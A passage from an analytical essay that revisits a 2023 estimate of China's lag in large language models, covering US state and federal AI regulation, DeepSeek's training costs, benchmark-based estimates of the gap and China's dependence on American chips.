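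Since then the administration has used the argument mostly against state AI laws. In late 2025 Trump wrote that without a single federal standard China "will easily catch us in the AI race", a post quoted in *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. After Republicans left the block out of the bill, Trump signed an executive order in December that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Alasdair Phillips-Robins (2025) of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, traced the order to Sacks's fear that conflicting state rules would make America lose the race. His colleague Scott Singer expected little of the order to survive in court.

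Congress has been divided. Axios' *Trump AI plan urges Congress to overrule states* (2026) reports that on the day the White House released its March plan, dozens of House Democrats introduced a bill to repeal the December order. In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

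By autumn 2026, Trump had qualified his position a little. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026) that he did not mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives that wording, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) also took him to mean international rules. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) has "robust" instead of "globalist", which would mean he was rejecting strong rules at home as well.

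The states have gone ahead regardless, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found in June, and three of them have begun to settle questions about disclosure and auditors that Xiao, Toner and Ding left open. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require these reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Liability is still in dispute, and the White House's March plan would shield developers from lawsuits.

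Under the model above, these duties seem to be a small burden. They require companies to publish, report and submit to audits, whereas Altman's licence would have made them wait for permission. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so its maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation is less than 0.2% of any such developer's annual revenue. Nobody has measured the delay such laws cause, but it would have to be long to eliminate even a short American lead.

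### Toner's and Ding's later views

Toner was on OpenAI's board when the article appeared and left in November 2023. In September 2024 she testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee and called for transparency requirements, outside audits and clearer liability rules. These proposals supplied much of the detail that the article had left out.

In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding argues that countries gain economic and military power from a general-purpose technology mainly by spreading it through the economy, and that inventing it first matters less. His main precedent is the United States between 1870 and 1914, which he says rose by adopting machine tools across almost every branch of industry, not by dominating new fields such as electricity and chemicals. He complains that analysts are preoccupied with which country will produce the next breakthrough, and in a footnote he cites his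 own 2023 article with Toner and Xiao as an example.

He still expects China to trail, but for different reasons. China ranked 83rd on an international index of information technology access and use, 67 places below the United States, and in 2018 American firms used cloud computing at more than twice the Chinese rate. Much of this evidence predates ChatGPT, so it is a weak guide to how fast Chinese companies will adopt LLMs. The Chinese government also appears to share his priorities. Transformer notes that the government's main AI plan aims to spread applications across industries and never mentions artificial general intelligence, the goal of the leading American labs.

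Ding's view weakens the race argument, because a few months' delay to a frontier model matters less if most of the benefit comes from years of adoption. But it doesn't support every kind of regulation, because Ding lists the Chinese government's rules on censorship and on where companies may store data among the causes of China's slow adoption. Rules on how businesses use AI could therefore harm the United States more than rules on how a few large developers build it.

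## How has the 2023 assessment held up since DeepSeek and Qwen?

The estimate that China was two or three years behind was too high. By one measure, a Chinese model passed GPT-4 fourteen months after its release, and in the first half of 2026 the gap was four to eight months by the main time-based measurements. But China has not pulled ahead, and its labs still depend on American chips, as Xiao, Toner and Ding said in 2023. The biggest change is that many Western companies now build on Chinese models.

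### Xiao's later statements

Xiao repeated the estimate on her own in February 2024, telling the *New York Times* that China was two to three years behind and that the models its companies built from scratch "aren't very good". The reporters' other sources said the gap was at least a year, which was closer. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests into one score, a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4 in May 2024, three months after the interview.

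DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released its V3 model in December 2024 and followed it in January 2025 with R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that V3 cost less than $6 million to train, and Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value in a day. Schwartz and Garfinkle (2025), in *After pouring billions into AI, venture capital faces a reckoning with DeepSeek*, reported that Xiao had read the company's technical papers and was more inclined than some to believe the figure. She said American technology giants had so much money that they didn't need to think about how fully they used their chips, many of which were "just sitting around".

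A week later she and Zhao published a longer analysis, Leonis Capital's *DeepSeek*. They called the story that DeepSeek had matched OpenAI for $5.5 million "totally overblown" and thought the company had probably spent close to $1 billion on infrastructure. This is consistent with what Xiao had told Fortune, since the $5.5 million is the cost of training one model and the $1 billion covers the company's computing equipment.

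Xiao and Zhao credited much of the saving to V3's design. Its 671 billion parameters are divided among many specialised parts called experts, and the model uses only 37 billion parameters to process each token. At the usual six calculations per parameter per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations (6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion). Using every parameter for every token would have taken 18 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations, so DeepSeek built a stronger model 21 months later with about a sixth of the compute.

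Other savings came from a compression method that cut the memory needed to keep track of a conversation by 93.3%, making the model cheaper to run, and from programming Nvidia chips at an unusually low level. Xiao and Zhao thought DeepSeek's engineers had probably learned this skill at High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, which had a background in high-speed trading.

The analysis is less reliable on R1. DeepSeek had the model write a group of answers to each problem, scored them, and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Xiao and Zhao wrote that this worked "without explicit correct answers", but DeepSeek scored mathematical answers by checking them against known solutions. They also wrote that OpenAI's competing model, o1, stayed "relatively static" during training while R1 improved. The flat line in their graph is the finished o1's score, drawn for comparison, and doesn't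 show o1's progress during training.

Xiao and Zhao judged V3 as good as OpenAI's GPT-4o and R1 competitive with o1 on reasoning. OpenAI had released GPT-4o seven months before V3, and a preview of o1 four months before R1. These comparisons imply a gap of months, a large change from what Xiao had said a year earlier. But she and Zhao mainly used the comparisons to draw lessons for start-ups, including that the next leaders in AI would be the companies that used models most creatively rather than those with the most resources.

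Xiao's comments in early 2026 were about Chinese AI companies' finances and didn't include a new estimate of the gap. In *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, Liu quotes her as saying that Chinese developers had "no other choice" but to publish their models, because Chinese consumers and businesses "do not pay for software". She also said that Chinese AI companies were going public early because they were "burning a lot of cash". Z.ai and MiniMax had just raised $560 million and $620 million on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Her explanation for open models is probably too simple. Other analysts told Liu that Alibaba uses free models to attract customers to its cloud service, and that published models would remain usable if Washington imposed sanctions on their developer.

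### The measured gap

Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months and was widest just before a Chinese model passed GPT-4. The GPT-4 comparison is the fairest test of the 2023 estimate, because GPT-4 was the best American model when the *Foreign Affairs* article appeared. The test is imprecise because Epoch's index scores GPT-4 at about 126, with a margin of error from 119 to 130.

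The gap has not shrunk steadily since then. In May 2025, a few months after R1, the security company Recorded Future (2025) estimated it at three to six months, based on public ratings. By December 2025, however, no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the gap on Epoch AI's index had grown to eight months.

Estimates from the spring of 2026 disagree:

- Stanford's AI Index found that the performance gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). In March, Anthropic's best model led by 2.7%.
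- The China analyst Kyle Chan, who testified to a House committee in April, put the gap at several months or more.
- The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and found it about eight months behind the American frontier.
- Epoch AI reported in late May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It did not compare countries, but nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

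In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasted his estimate with a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released ten weeks later, citing the model as a sign that Chinese models were advancing at "astonishing speed".

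### Why the estimates differ

The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement. By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI found a lag four times as long, partly because it included tests whose questions are not public. Its results for V4 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 show where the two differed most:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
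|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (non-public set) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (non-public) | Rewriting software in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

Training on public questions, or on similar ones, can raise a model's score without making it much more capable. That can't be the whole explanation, because the difference was largest on the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from a platform that anyone can use. The mathematics and science tests have also become so easy that they no longer separate strong models.

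CAISI combined the results with a method from educational testing, in which each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then put capability on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800. That 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI has a stake in the result, since its work is meant to "secure and advance American leadership", according to NIST, its parent agency. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

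Stanford's 2.7% is harder to interpret. Earlier editions of the AI Index took this comparison from LMArena, a site where users see two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. If the 2026 edition did the same, the 2.7% lead is about 40 points on a rating of about 1,500, and users would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time. These votes reflect what people like in everyday conversation, and many everyday questions are too easy to reveal a difference in capability.

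Converting a difference in scores into months adds another source of disagreement, as the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* New models arrive at intervals and rarely have identical scores. Suppose American labs release a model that scores 100 in January and another that scores 120 in July, and a Chinese lab releases one that scores 115 in December. The gap is eleven months if measured from the last American model it beat, and five months if measured from the next one above it. A straight line between the two American models reaches 115 in mid-May, which gives a gap of six and a half months. scaling01 prefers to fit lines like this to the data. CAISI also uses trend lines, whereas Epoch AI counts from the day the American frontier passed the Chinese score.

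All of these estimates leave out unreleased models. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), said in January 2026 that the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies hold back many of their models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. OpenAI, for example, announced o3 and its test results in December 2024 but did not release the model until April 2025. Counting from the announcement would lengthen the eight-month gap of December 2025 to about twelve months.

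CAISI's and Epoch AI's figures are probably the best guide to released models, because both combine many tests and report the gap as time. They point to a gap of roughly four to eight months in the spring of 2026, and a longer one if unreleased models count. The 2023 estimate of "years, not months" was doubtful by May 2024 and has been wrong since.

### Has China surged ahead?

Xiao, Toner and Ding also argued that China was not poised to surge ahead, and so far they have been right. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Stanford's finding that the two countries had "traded the lead multiple times" since early 2025 is evidence against their view, but a brief tie, such as the one Stanford recorded for R1 in February 2025, is not a surge. The page of the State of AI Report that tracks Chinese models lists none that had taken and held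 first place on LMArena by mid-2026.

Chinese developers have been cautious too. Justin Lin, then the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told the same January meeting that the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years was below 20%, and that even 20% was "very optimistic". Zhang Chi, who worked at ByteDance's AI lab until 2026, also thinks the gap is widening, according to Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*. Lab leaders who want more chips and money have a reason to sound worried, but Zhang had already left for a university post.

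More Chinese labs are near the frontier now than in 2023. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found that the model trailed the best American ones but was ahead of every other Chinese model. It also said that a growing number of Chinese companies were competing at that level. A setback at one company would therefore matter less than it would have when Baidu's Ernie Bot was the country's main hope.

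A ranking of models also leaves out much of what China is trying to do. Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers and companies were running "several different AI races", in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in the physical world. *Two Loops* (2026), a report from the USCC, a congressional commission on China, likewise describes a strategy of winning through widespread use and steady improvement. China could lead in some of these areas without ever having the best model. Such a lead would not refute the 2023 article, which was about LLMs, but it would make the article's main measure less important.

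### Dependence on American research and models

In 2023 and early 2024, many Chinese developers built on American models such as Meta's Llama. That has largely reversed. Qwen overtook Llama in September 2025 as the most downloaded family of open models on Hugging Face, Liu reports, and Airbnb uses it for customer service. USCC counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. Singapore's national AI programme is building its main model on Qwen, according to The Decoder. Fortune (2026) describes Qwen as a compelling option for start-ups that don't want to pay OpenAI or Anthropic.

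This is better evidence that Chinese models are good value than that they are the best. A cheaper model is good enough for many routine tasks, and Mozilla's technology chief told Axios that it can cost up to 50 times less. But few companies would have built products on the Chinese models of 2023 at any price.

Chinese labs still learn from American models, but in less visible ways. One is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. In September 2025 DeepSeek admitted that it had "unintentionally" distilled ChatGPT and Claude, according to a comment published by King's College London. Zhang described the use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as ubiquitous at ByteDance, and discussed the shortcuts Chinese labs take to catch up. So the comparison with a slower cyclist in the leaders' slipstream still partly holds, though it was always incomplete.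 CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that DeepSeek had in some cases used ideas American companies already knew, but had also made "genuine technological breakthroughs of its own". Leonis Capital noted that DeepSeek's method for saving memory had attracted the attention of leading American labs.

Gregory and Hammond have criticised American observers for wrongly believing that China could not innovate. This criticism only partly fits the 2023 article. Xiao, Toner and Ding described Chinese labs as they were at the time and allowed that China might improve, but they misjudged the timing. The criticism better fits Xiao's February 2024 remark, because DeepSeek released V3, which it had built from scratch, only ten months later.

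Some Chinese researchers still draw a similar distinction between catching up and leading. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now Tencent's chief AI scientist, told the January meeting that China could "very quickly catch up or replicate" foreign advances and sometimes improve on them. He said the "one key problem" it still had to solve was whether it could create new paradigms. He blamed a shortage of people willing to take risks, not a lack of talent.

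### Dependence on American chips

The claim about chips has held up best. DeepSeek learned to do more with American chips but still depended on them, and its V3 model ran on Nvidia chips. Its success looked at first like evidence against the claim and against export controls, but Heim and Huang pointed out that effective restrictions began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them a failure. According to King's College London, DeepSeek could draw on chips stockpiled before the ban. An insider's claim that it also had 50,000 of Nvidia's more advanced H100s is disputed, and Nvidia said its own review found the claim inaccurate.

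By January 2026, lab leaders were calling computing power their main obstacle. American infrastructure was 10 to 100 times larger, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. Lin said that American companies were putting "massive compute" into research on the next generation of models while his own team was "stretched thin". This counts against Xiao and Zhao's forecast that resources would matter less, at least for companies that train frontier models.

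Export controls barred Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Rubin. Trump had approved sales of the older H200, and Liu cites a Reuters report that Beijing had given DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent conditional permission to buy some. Beijing hesitated because it wanted companies to use Chinese chips, but domestic manufacturers could not make enough.

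Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), a report on China's main AI conference that summer, found that Chinese companies still trained frontier models largely on Blackwell-class chips, which they used through partners abroad. Huawei's alternative was the Atlas 950, which links 8,192 of the company's own chips to make up for their individual weakness. This approach is expensive but workable for training, but it does much less to reduce the cost of running models for customers, which is important to companies that compete on price.

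Money may become less of a constraint for Chinese AI companies, which Xiao had described as short of cash. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, which would be one of the largest private investments in any AI company. The money would buy many chips, but DeepSeek would still need permission to import the best ones or a partner abroad to run them.
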